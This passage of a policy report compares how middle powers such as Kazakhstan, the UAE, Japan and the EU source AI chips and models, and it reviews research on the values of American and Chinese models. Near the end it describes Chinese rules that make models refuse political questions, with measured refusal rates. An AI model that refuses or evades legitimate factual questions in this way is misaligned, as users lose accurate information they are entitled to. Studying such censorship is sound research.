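American AI also depends on foreign suppliers. ASML's lithography machines print the circuits onto the most advanced chips. South Korean companies lead in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy. Brookings also lists Japanese and European optics, wafers and materials, and argues that mutual dependence gives all sides a reason for restraint. Winter-Levy likewise thinks a position in the supply chain may be the best protection some middle powers can get if Washington starts rationing its strongest models.

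Commercial interests also discourage Washington from withdrawing access, even from countries that make nothing it needs. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers, even inferior ones. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement in June partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

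The June order still fits the theory poorly. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea lost access along with everyone else, and Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a press report suggesting that close allies would get no exemption. Supply-chain leverage can restrain a government only if someone weighs the costs before acting. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and that none was required. Because the order was not aimed at these countries, it is weak evidence of how Washington would behave in a deliberate confrontation with one of them, but it does show that supply-chain leverage offers little protection against a hasty decision about something else.

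Using the leverage would be hard too. Washington can have a model switched off within hours, while a halt in sales of new lithography machines would take months or years to reduce the supply of chips. The country imposing the halt would immediately hurt its own exporters, and eventually its own supply of processors. Washington also has a say over where ASML sells. Brookings advises against using these positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Most countries also have no company like ASML. Kenya and Chile, for example, can write demanding rules for AI companies but have no comparable control over the production of AI chips.

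## What have middle powers chosen, and what do their people use?

The six countries and the European Union compared here all depend on American chips, and all have or are developing their own models. They differ more in who runs their data centres and whose models they build on. Their citizens mostly choose for themselves, and the available figures suggest that most pick an American chatbot.

### The United Arab Emirates

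The UAE has cheap electricity and a lot of public money, and has committed $200 billion to AI infrastructure. Its best-known project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi and the first foreign site of OpenAI's Stargate programme. Chatham House counts the UAE among the countries that have "picked a side", and thinks the country aims to turn the superpowers' rivalry into investment and partnerships.

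That description fits the country's data centres better than its models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained the country's best-known models, the Falcon family, from scratch. The developers of the newer K2 Think started from Alibaba's Qwen, and buying American computing power did not prevent them from using a Chinese model.

### Kazakhstan's two memberships

Kazakhstan has also attracted American computing companies with cheap power. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia processors. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. The minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, says the plan is for 100,000 processors and $10 billion of investment. According to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese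 AI Initiatives* (2026), construction has begun, and Madiyev hopes to open the first 186 megawatts in 2027.

Kazakhstan's models have both American and Chinese origins. The developers of KazLLM and Sherkala, its two flagship Kazakh-language models, built them on Meta's Llama. Another national model, AlemLLM, came from a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI. Alekeyev (2026), in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*, notes that teachers across the country received OpenAI licences. Google has also agreed to run a cloud node in Astana. But *China Tech Stack Reports*, from the American foreign-policy institute GMF, found that Central Asian states already depend on Russia and China at every layer of their technology.

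The government has been just as even-handed in its diplomacy. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June and became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) three weeks later. Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government wants AI to become an export industry. It hopes Pax Silica will bring investment and a chance to move from selling raw minerals to processing them and making battery and chip parts, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026).

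Joining both groups also continues Kazakhstan's old foreign policy. Harvard's Belfer Center (2026) describes the country as a "hedger" that leans towards China to protect itself from Russia, and towards the United States, Europe, Turkey and others to protect itself from both China and Russia.

The two commitments don't obviously conflict on paper. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) notes that the Pax Silica declaration is non-binding, though it sets expectations about screening investments and protecting sensitive technology. WAICO is a formal intergovernmental organisation, but Kazakhstan's published summary of its founding agreement mentions no commitments on data sharing, computing access, procurement or controlled technology. The two could still conflict later, for example if Kazakhstan joined a WAICO computing project while importing restricted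 American chips.

Kazakhstan can bargain with its uranium. It produced about 40% of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. This may protect its place in a supply-chain coalition, but perhaps not its chip imports. In January, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg was asked about countries close to China, including Kazakhstan. He said that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity", and distinguished minerals from chipmaking. Washington could therefore keep buying uranium while withholding chips. In a later article, The Times of Central Asia found no public evidence that Washington had formally asked Kazakhstan to choose between the groups.

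Most accounts call Kazakhstan the only country in both WAICO and Pax Silica. But Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which relies on the Kazakh AI ministry, lists Qatar, another Pax Silica member, among the 29 governments that signed WAICO's founding document. The ministry may be mistaken, or Qatar may have signed without completing its membership. If the ministry is right, Washington agreed to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips only four months after Qatar signed on as a WAICO founder.

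### Japan and South Korea

Japan's Noetra project aims to produce models for robots and factories, where Japanese companies already have skills and data. SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda own most of Noetra, which is a private company. The government commissions the work, according to The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*. The project is part of the government's FRONTia programme. The market-research company IDC (2026) says FRONTia will receive one trillion yen in total, with 387.3 billion of it in the first year.

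Construction for the project's 27,500 Nvidia processors is due to start in April 2027 and operations in June 2028, according to Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*. Until then, Noetra will use computers run by providers based in Japan. It plans to start with a model that reasons and follows instructions in Japanese, then build one that handles text, images, video and sound together by fiscal 2028 and one that understands physical space by fiscal 2030. It intends to release its models in stages, and NVIDIA (2026) says they will be open.

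The companies' stated reasons are mostly industrial. SoftBank's chief executive wants Japanese businesses to be able to use their data securely inside Japan, and NEC's chief executive says Japanese models would give the country more options, which matters for economic security. IDC calls the result "a sovereignty built on dependence". The dependence goes beyond chips. In the week of the Noetra announcement, most of Japan's robotics industry signed up to use Nvidia's open models of the physical world.

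South Korea has set itself a harder goal. According to Chatham House, it announced $75 billion of investment in sovereign AI in June 2025, and its lead strategist called for "full-stack" sovereignty and freedom from the "neo-imperialism" of the race between America and China. In its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, groups of Korean companies compete for public support. Brookings reports that Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models, although critics have questioned how Korean some of the project's models are.

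The full stack remains out of reach, because South Korea still depends on American companies for AI processors and cloud services.

### Europe

The EU wants to build AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for developing advanced models. In February 2025 it set a goal of €20 billion for them, as part of a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven sites. The EU and national governments offered up to €10 billion, about half of it from the EU, and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors.

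Brookings complains that the public commitment has shrunk over 18 months and points out that five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. It blames member states for competing over where the computers will go, whose national champion will lead and who will pay.

Mistral is France's most important contribution. The company still develops models, but it now also sells European computing capacity and hosts other developers' models. It relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft as a financier and customer, so a European government that chooses Mistral gets a European model that depends considerably on American companies. The government still gets a developer subject to European law, which has some value after the events of June.

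The EU's public plans emphasize values more than those of the other cases. Its 2025 action plan for AI promotes democratic values and cultural diversity. European researchers are also developing OpenEuroLLM, a set of open multilingual models that others can adapt.

### India and Indonesia

India and Indonesia say their national models are mainly for public services and local languages. India wants AI to support health care, farming and welfare in its many languages. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI is a set of open models for local languages, built by a public–private partnership that includes Nvidia. The Indonesian government's strategy stresses avoiding foreign dependence, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's role. Singapore's SEA-LION is a similar project for all of Southeast Asia.

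The Hudson Institute (2026) argues that developing countries in the region find Chinese offers hard to resist because they bring immediate benefits, even where American technology is more advanced. Google, which competes for the same customers, sponsored that research, but the argument is plausible. Malaysia has both Amazon and Alibaba data centres, which shows that a country can accept both American and Chinese offers.

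| | Chips | Cloud and data centres | Models | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | American | Stargate UAE, with American and Emirati companies | Falcon, trained from scratch; K2 Think, first built on Alibaba's Qwen | Attract investment |
| Kazakhstan | Nvidia | State supercomputers; Firebird site; Google node agreed | KazLLM and Sherkala on Meta's Llama; AlemLLM with China's 01.AI | Depend less on oil |
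| Japan | Nvidia | Japan-based providers; own cluster due June 2028 | Noetra, in development | Industry and economic security |
| South Korea | American processors, Korean memory | Partly American | Competing Korean consortia | Autonomy from both powers |
| European Union | Mostly American | Largely American; up to seven gigafactories out to tender | Mistral; OpenEuroLLM | Competitiveness and democratic values |
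| India | Largely American | Largely American | Own language models | Public services and languages |
| Indonesia | Nvidia; local buyers now need an American licence | American chip rule favours American operators | Sahabat-AI | Public services and languages |

### Why the choices differ

The most common arrangement is a national or regional model running on American chips. The chips are American because China can't yet export comparable ones in large numbers. Governments have more choice over models, and that choice seems to depend mostly on domestic industry. Japan and South Korea have electronics and manufacturing companies that can help pay for training and have a use for the models. Kazakhstan has no comparable industry, so its developers adapted Llama and worked with a Chinese partner. The UAE fits this pattern less well. It had the money and skill to train Falcon from scratch, yet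 K2 Think's developers began with Qwen, presumably because they saw little point in paying to train a similar model when Alibaba releases Qwen for free.

Language is the reason a country without such companies wants a national model. Energy and minerals affect a country's bargaining position more than they affect which model it chooses. The UAE and Kazakhstan both offer cheap electricity and have attracted American data-centre projects far larger than their home markets would justify.

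Security ties only partly explain which suppliers a country chooses. Japan is an American treaty ally, and Noetra's announced plans include no Chinese supplier. But Saudi Arabia, another American security partner, uses Huawei's cloud for government services while its state-owned company HUMAIN invests in Arabic models. Chatham House finds this puzzling because the country is seeking independence while using infrastructure that depends heavily on China.

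These are prominent cases, and Japan and South Korea have both strong industries and American alliances, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of industry and alliance. A country with strong industry and no alliance would be a better test, but the best example is China, which is one of the two suppliers.

### How many people use AI?

Microsoft publishes the most detailed estimates of AI use by country, counting people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given quarter. It estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age population did so in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% in the first. The UAE led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reports Microsoft's figures as 40.6% for South Korea, 33.0% for the United States and 24.7% for Japan. France stood at 47.8% in the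 first quarter, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

A country's spending on its own models is evidently a poor guide to how many of its people use AI. Japan is putting a trillion yen into FRONTia, but a smaller share of people use AI there than in France or the United States.

Microsoft can't observe all these people directly, so its estimate starts with anonymised activity on more than a billion Windows devices, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). The *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) describes how the researchers then take the share of Windows users who use AI, estimate how many people in the country have a desktop computer, and use the national ratio of mobile to desktop use to estimate AI use among everyone else. The result is probably reliable enough for Norway. It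 is less reliable for countries where most people go online only by phone, because the few who own a Windows computer may be richer and more likely to use AI than their neighbours. The reported gap between rich countries (28.8%) and poorer ones (16.2%) therefore depends heavily on the adjustment for people without desktop computers.

The headline figures also don't show whose AI people use. An Emirati who uses ChatGPT counts the same as one who uses K2 Think.

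### Whose chatbots do people visit?

*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), by Wang and Siler-Evans of RAND, an American research institute, compares website traffic to American and Chinese AI services from 135 countries. In August 2025 American services received about 93% of the nearly 8.2 billion visits. Visits to Chinese services had risen by 460% in two months earlier that year, when DeepSeek took off, but from a low base, and by August they were still only about 570 million a month.

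The study covered seven American and thirteen Chinese services, according to Conversable Economist's *US-China Competition for AI Markets* (2026). It excluded French, Korean and other chatbots, however popular, so 93% is the American share of visits to those twenty services only. Counting website visits also leaves out the use of phone apps and downloaded models. If our ministry ran its pensions chatbot on its own copy of Qwen, a million citizens could use a Chinese model every month without adding any visits to the Chinese total. The numbers are also more than a year old, and Chinese developers have released much stronger models since.

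Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share vary widely by country. *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ClickOrlando, reports shares of 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba. EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* adds a figure of about 43% for Russia and says DeepSeek is gaining users in price-sensitive markets. DeepSeek's share remained low in North America and Europe.

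American services face restrictions in several of the countries where DeepSeek is strongest, so its lead there is weak evidence of what people would choose freely. DeepSeek also tended to do well where it was the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei. A free, preinstalled chatbot may raise China's market share in a poor country more than any agreement that country's government signs. Few people in Belarus and Cuba use AI, so even a large market share there amounts to a small number of users.

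Official choice and actual use differ most visibly in South Korea. The government is pursuing full-stack sovereignty to escape dependence on foreign AI, but at the end of 2025 the country was the second-largest market for paid ChatGPT subscriptions, according to The Decoder. Koreans may switch when the national models improve.

### What do software developers use?

Chinese models do much better among developers, who often care more about price than about a familiar brand. Some evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers use many companies' models through one connection and measures traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (Lv, 2026) reports that in one week of March 2026, five of OpenRouter's nine most-used models were Chinese, including the top four, and Chinese models were ahead of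 American ones for the third week running.

An earlier study of 100 trillion tokens found that Chinese open-weight models grew from 1.2% of usage in late 2024 to nearly 30% in 2025. The second figure is probably a peak, though people often quote it as an average. Gizmochina, a technology news site, also reports that Western closed models had about 70% of usage and that Chinese open models matched all other open models combined. An equal split of the remaining 30% would give the Chinese models an average of about 15%.

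OpenRouter's figures have a different bias from RAND's. They leave out, for example, a bank that buys directly from OpenAI or Microsoft. A cheap model can also generate a huge number of tokens on a long programming task, so its share of tokens may be much larger than its share of spending.

The breakdown by country is even harder to interpret. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* ranks the United States first, followed by Singapore, Germany and China. Singapore has only about six million people, so many of the companies behind its traffic probably have users elsewhere. We can't tell from these rankings how much Indonesians or Malaysians rely on Chinese models.

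Download counts don't fill the gap left by RAND's method, because they don't measure how much a model is used. A developer may download ten models to test them and use only one, while a company may download a single copy and serve a whole country with it. Outsiders can't easily see how much an organisation uses a model it has downloaded. Chinese influence through open weights could therefore be considerably larger than any of these measures suggest, especially in products that carry another company's name.

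### Is the world dividing into two AI blocs?

Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) described maps of a "new Cold War" that spread online in August 2026, with Pax Silica signatories in blue and WAICO members in red. Experts quoted in Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026) said countries may have less and less time to choose freely between the two.

The maps show fairly accurately who signed what, with Kazakhstan and possibly Qatar in both colours. But the two groups have just over fifty members between them, so most of the world's governments belong to neither, even counting every EU country. Some members have also sought ties with the other side. Uzbekistan signed up to WAICO while seeking more cooperation with the United States, according to bne IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026).

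The maps are a much worse guide to which technology countries use. Kazakhstan is red but uses Nvidia chips, and the UAE is blue although its K2 Think model was built on Qwen, a Chinese model. If the world had split into two technology blocs, we would expect people in WAICO countries to use mostly Chinese chatbots and developers in Pax Silica countries to avoid Chinese models. RAND's figures are evidence against the first, since a 93% American share leaves little room for a large bloc of people using Chinese chatbots. OpenRouter's figures are less direct evidence against the second, because the United States generates the most traffic on a marketplace where Chinese models have led. The closest thing to a separate bloc of users is the countries where American services face restrictions, such as China, Russia, Belarus and Cuba.

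An American official told Reuters in August that the United States wanted the two technology ecosystems to be more clearly separate. It could best force that separation through chips, since every country in the table depends on American ones and none has a Chinese replacement at the same scale. If Kazakhstan had to leave one of its two groups, leaving Pax Silica would probably do it more harm, because its supercomputers and planned data centres all depend on American export licences.

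## Do American and Chinese models express different moral and social values?

American and Chinese models give similar answers to questions about private morality, and both tend to answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. They differ more on politics, particularly on China's leaders and critics. Much of the evidence comes from questionnaires written for humans, and a model's answers can change with the wording of the questions, so the direction of a finding is usually more reliable than its size.

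### How researchers measure a model's values

Researchers give a model questions that pollsters have already asked people in several countries, then calculate which country's answers are closest to the model's. The questions often come from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, family and migration in dozens of countries. A model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so researchers often ask each question many times and average the answers.

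In an invented example, a model and people in two countries each rate two actions from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

| | Divorce | Hitting a child as punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, average | 7 | 3 |
| Country B, average | 4 | 6 |
| Model | 8 | 4 |

The model is one point from Country A on each question, for a total distance of 2. It is four points from Country B on divorce and two on punishment, for a total of 6, so it is closer to Country A. But a model that answered 10 and 1 would also be closer to Country A, with a distance of 5 compared with 11 from Country B, even though its views would be more extreme than the average in either country. Similarly, a model described as "closer to Americans" may not be much like Americans.

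Some researchers instead use cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of answers and ignores any general tendency to give high or low numbers. The model and Country A both rate divorce four points above punishment, so they score 1, the maximum. Country B ranks the two actions in the opposite order, so it and the model score −1, the minimum. Unrelated patterns score about 0.

### Chinese models, American answers

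Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, used cosine similarity to compare the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models with those of people from both countries. In the first questionnaire, respondents say how well 36 statements about care, equality, merit, loyalty, authority and purity describe them. The second has 19 World Values Survey questions on whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. About 500 people in each country had answered the first questionnaire, and more than 2,300 in each the second.

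The models answered both questionnaires more like Americans than like Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Chinese respondents was 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the other questionnaire, the researchers found no evidence that a model's origin affected the gap.

A few subjects account for much of the difference. Models and Americans gave high ratings to statements about caring for others, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. Both groups were also more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents, and less accepting of corporal punishment and benefit fraud. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, although the Chinese government requires Chinese models to embody "socialist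 core values".

Asking the questions in Chinese or telling a model that it came from China made little difference. On the World Values Survey questions, matching either the respondents' language or their nationality raised a model's similarity to them by about 0.04.

The main analysis of the World Values Survey leaves out five of the twenty models, three American and two Chinese, because each refused at least one question every time it was asked. Most of the five answered once the researchers gave them a nationality, and the lean towards Americans remained, so leaving them out probably doesn't explain that lean.

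### Evidence that models take after their makers

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website, and asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) whether they agreed. They converted the answers into scores on the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture, which include acceptance of hierarchy, individualism and indulgence. For example, the American models generally agreed that employers should not be allowed to offer unpaid internships, which counts as opposing hierarchy, while the Chinese models tended to disagree. On all six dimensions, the differences between the American and Chinese models resembled those between American and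 Chinese people.

This headline comparison uses only the statements on which the two pairs of models disagreed, so it shows how they differ but not how often. When Negru and colleagues included every relevant statement, Qwen still fitted the Chinese pattern but DeepSeek did not. DeepSeek was about as opposed to hierarchy as the American models and was the most indulgent of the four.

The two American models also differed from each other. On a scale from −2 to 2 for acceptance of hierarchy, GPT scored −0.10 and Llama −0.52 in English, while Qwen scored −0.04 in Chinese. GPT was much closer to Qwen than to Llama. With only two models per country, it is hard to tell a national difference from a difference between companies. The same four models classified the answers as hierarchical or indulgent, although human checkers mostly agreed with their labels.

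The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Haslett and colleagues measured how closely all of a model's answers resembled those of people, whereas the debate study's main comparison shows only the direction in which the models differ. A Chinese model could give mostly American answers and still lean slightly more towards China than an American model does, as the 0.03 difference suggests. Also, one study mainly covered personal conduct, while the other covered contested public questions, such as renewable energy and the right to die.

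The political differences are clearer. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models in late 2024 to describe 3,991 political figures, using whichever of the UN's six official languages each model supported. They then showed each model its own descriptions in new conversations and asked how favourably each one portrayed its subject. Asking for descriptions instead of opinions is closer to ordinary use, since people ask chatbots who Edward Snowden is more often than they ask them to rate euthanasia from 1 to 10.

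Buyl and colleagues found that American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models writing in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Both the language and the model's origin differ in this comparison, and the researchers acknowledge that the two are hard to separate. They also compared models only with each other, so their results can't show whether a Chinese model's politics match those of Chinese people.

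Models from the same country also differed greatly. Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable than other Chinese models to figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model preferred those associated with central planning. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty. A ministry's choice between Chinese and American models therefore only partly determines which values it gets.

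### Do models favour their home countries?

Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked four models to rate world leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than GPT-4o, Grok and France's Mistral did, and higher still when the question was in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. But it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and in English it gave its highest country ratings to Taiwan and Japan, so it was pro-Chinese only by comparison with the other models. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the others did.

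Much of this favouritism may come from post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and chat versions of seven small open-weight models. They gave the models invented disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably, to catch models that simply preferred the first answer.

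Post-training moved six of the seven models towards their maker's side. The three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. The fourth, Yi, became less favourable. Qwen 2.5 changed the most. Its base version showed no clear preference, but its chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. None of the other Chinese chat models clearly favoured China.

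The way models are trained may explain why Chinese models can express American moral values and Chinese political positions. American and Chinese developers pre-train their models on much of the same web text, about half of it English, and a company can then add its own or its government's political positions in post-training. Post-training might also contribute to the shared moral values. Haslett and colleagues suggest that training a model to be harmless could move its answers on care closer to those of Americans, and that distillation from American models could pass on their values. Companies reveal too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much each of these factors matters.

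### Asking a model to answer as someone else

The easiest remedy for a ministry that dislikes a model's outlook is to instruct the model to answer as a person from the ministry's country would. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested this on eight models with Hofstede's questionnaire, for China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. When the prompt specified no nationality, five of the eight models gave answers closest to those of the United States, and DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, came closest of all.

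The instruction brought seven of the eight models closer to the requested countries overall, though often not very close. DeepSeek-V3's total distance from China over the six dimensions fell from 314 points to 189, which was still almost twice its distance from the United States without the instruction. No model came very close to China. The instruction worked worse for France, where every model told to be French ended up nearer to the American scores than to the French ones.

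One result casts doubt on the method. With no nationality specified, Meta's Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran. It seems more likely that six scores from a short questionnaire describe a model's values poorly than that an American company built a model with an Iranian outlook.

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three American models for advice on ten personal dilemmas from users in ten countries, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents to work abroad. Two other models scored how individualist the advice was from 1 to 5, and he compared those scores with World Values Survey answers from each country. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria, but it reversed for Japan because the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than the survey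 shows them to be.

The models adapted their advice somewhat to the user's country. Advice to Americans averaged 4.23, while advice to users who wrote in English but said they came from another country averaged 3.71. The models were more deferential to workplace authority than expected from the surveys, advising users to be cautious about challenging a manager.

The average gap is hard to interpret because it compares a rating of advice with survey answers on a related subject, such as attitudes to divorce for the question about arranged marriage. The same calculation, applied to the published scores, puts the advice to Americans about 0.65 points above American values, so either the models are more individualist than Americans or the two scales don't line up. The audit included no Chinese models, so it can't show whether Qwen would give a user in Lagos different advice.

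### How much do the answers mean?

One objection to all the questionnaire studies is that models' opinions aren't stable enough to measure this way. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five American and French models by reversing the order of the possible answers, or by asking for a number instead of words. These trivial changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. A model's similarity to a culture on some subjects also didn't predict its similarity on others.

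In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeatedly asked 12 models from several countries the same ten survey questions, varying the wording and tone of the instructions. In 42% of the cases they could measure, one model's answers to a question varied more than the answers differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings. On a well-known map of national values, a change of tone alone could move a model as far as the distance between some countries.

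Even so, all ten models they could place, including Alibaba's Qwen and 01.AI's Yi, fell in the self-expression half of the map, where Western countries tend to be. The general Western lean therefore holds up despite the objection, because it appears across different questionnaires, models and research teams, but claims that a model is closest to one particular country do not. Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English. Haslett and colleagues found the same lean when they tested in Chinese, but few of these studies cover Kazakh or Indonesian.

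A model could also answer questions consistently but act in ways that don't match its answers. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "response-behavior gap" and points out that people's real moral decisions also often differ from what they say they would do.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the values that models report predict the choices they make. They gave five American and five Chinese models 3,000 real dilemmas from Reddit and asked them to choose between actions that each represented a value, such as security, tradition or benevolence. A model's answers to a values questionnaire predicted its choices only weakly, with an average correlation of about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The figure for 47 American participants was about 0.4.

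But the ten models made almost identical choices. The correlation between how often any two models chose each value was at least 0.99, whichever country they came from. This supports the finding that American and Chinese models have similar everyday morals, without relying on the models' descriptions of their own values. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models' choices also correlated at 0.99 with the average of the human participants. Perhaps some of the actions simply sounded more sensible than others. The study included no Chinese participants, so it can't show whose morals the models share. Choosing from a list also differs from advising a user over a long conversation.

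The direction of the political findings also holds up. Buyl and colleagues' results don't rely on a model's stated opinions, and Chang and colleagues found the same tilt in DeepSeek's ratings of Xi. Bladon and Bent's results need more caution because their test forced models to pick a side. Khan and colleagues found that an earlier result about models' preferences did not hold up once they allowed indifference as an answer. Forced choice alone can't explain why Qwen's base and chat versions answered so differently, but it may exaggerate how often the chat version would take China's side in an ordinary conversation.

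Favourability scores also don't capture a model's refusal to discuss a person. Buyl and colleagues discarded descriptions that didn't match the person's Wikipedia summary, which probably removed most refusals, so their figures may understate how differently Chinese models treat Beijing's critics.

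## Which political subjects do Chinese models avoid, and why?

Chinese models most often avoid protests, dissidents, the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans, and the status of Taiwan. They refuse far more requests about China than about other countries, although some also recite Beijing's official phrases when asked about politics in Estonia or Australia. Chinese regulations explain much of this, but models developed under the same regulations behave very differently.

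### What the rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before its public launch.

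Technical standards specify how a company should check its model. TC260, a committee of the national standards body, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A full national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has applied since 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft it.

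The 2025 standard lists 31 risks. Eight of them count as violations of socialist values, from subversion to pornography, and the rest include discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. Each company prepares three sets of test questions.

| Question set | Minimum size | Subjects | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2,000 | All 31 risks | At least 90% of sampled answers contain none of the risks |
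| Must refuse | 500 | Socialist values and discrimination | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Must not refuse | 500 | China's political system, history, culture and heroes; also gender, age, health and others | Model refuses no more than 5% |

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, describes the 5% ceiling on refusals as part of the 2,000-question test, but the official text applies it to a separate set of questions. That set is partly about Chinese politics, so a company can't comply by making its model refuse every question about China's system or history. The model has to answer within the permitted limits, which gives companies a reason to teach it approved answers. A count of refusals would miss these.

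A company needs only 50 questions on each risk listed under socialist values, so subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism could make up as few as 150 of the content test's 2,000 questions (7.5%). A model that failed all of them could still reach 90%. But the same three risks must make up at least 60 of the refusal test's 500 questions (12%), so a model that answered them all instead of refusing would probably miss the 95% mark.

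*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment report that the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also audited models itself, with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions.

Each company also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it every week. The company can use the list to filter training data, check what users type and spot-check answers. The standard sets a minimum number of keywords for each risk but doesn't specify the keywords, and companies don't publish their lists.

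Companies can't pass the content test with filters alone, because the 90% mark applies to the model's output before any other software processes it. The standard suggests further training on safety examples as one way to reach that mark. It also bars companies from using any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". A companion standard covers training data in more detail. It treats criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety problem, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft.

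The 2024 document applies to services offered to the public within China, so it doesn't require a company to restrict the weights it publishes for foreigners. But a company that trains one model for both markets may still export the restrictions if they persist in downloaded copies.

### Which questions go unanswered

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. They chose subjects from social media posts that Chinese censors had removed, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. The questions were requests to "tell me about" a person, event, organisation or law.

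When asked political questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. But seven of the nine models date from 2023, and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o are from 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current products.

The ranking of subjects by how often models refuse them is probably more durable. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democracy movements, such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989, followed by ethnic issues, local protests and religious issues such as Falun Gong. It seldom refused questions about Chinese leaders and policies. Pan and Xu found a similar ranking in the other Chinese models.

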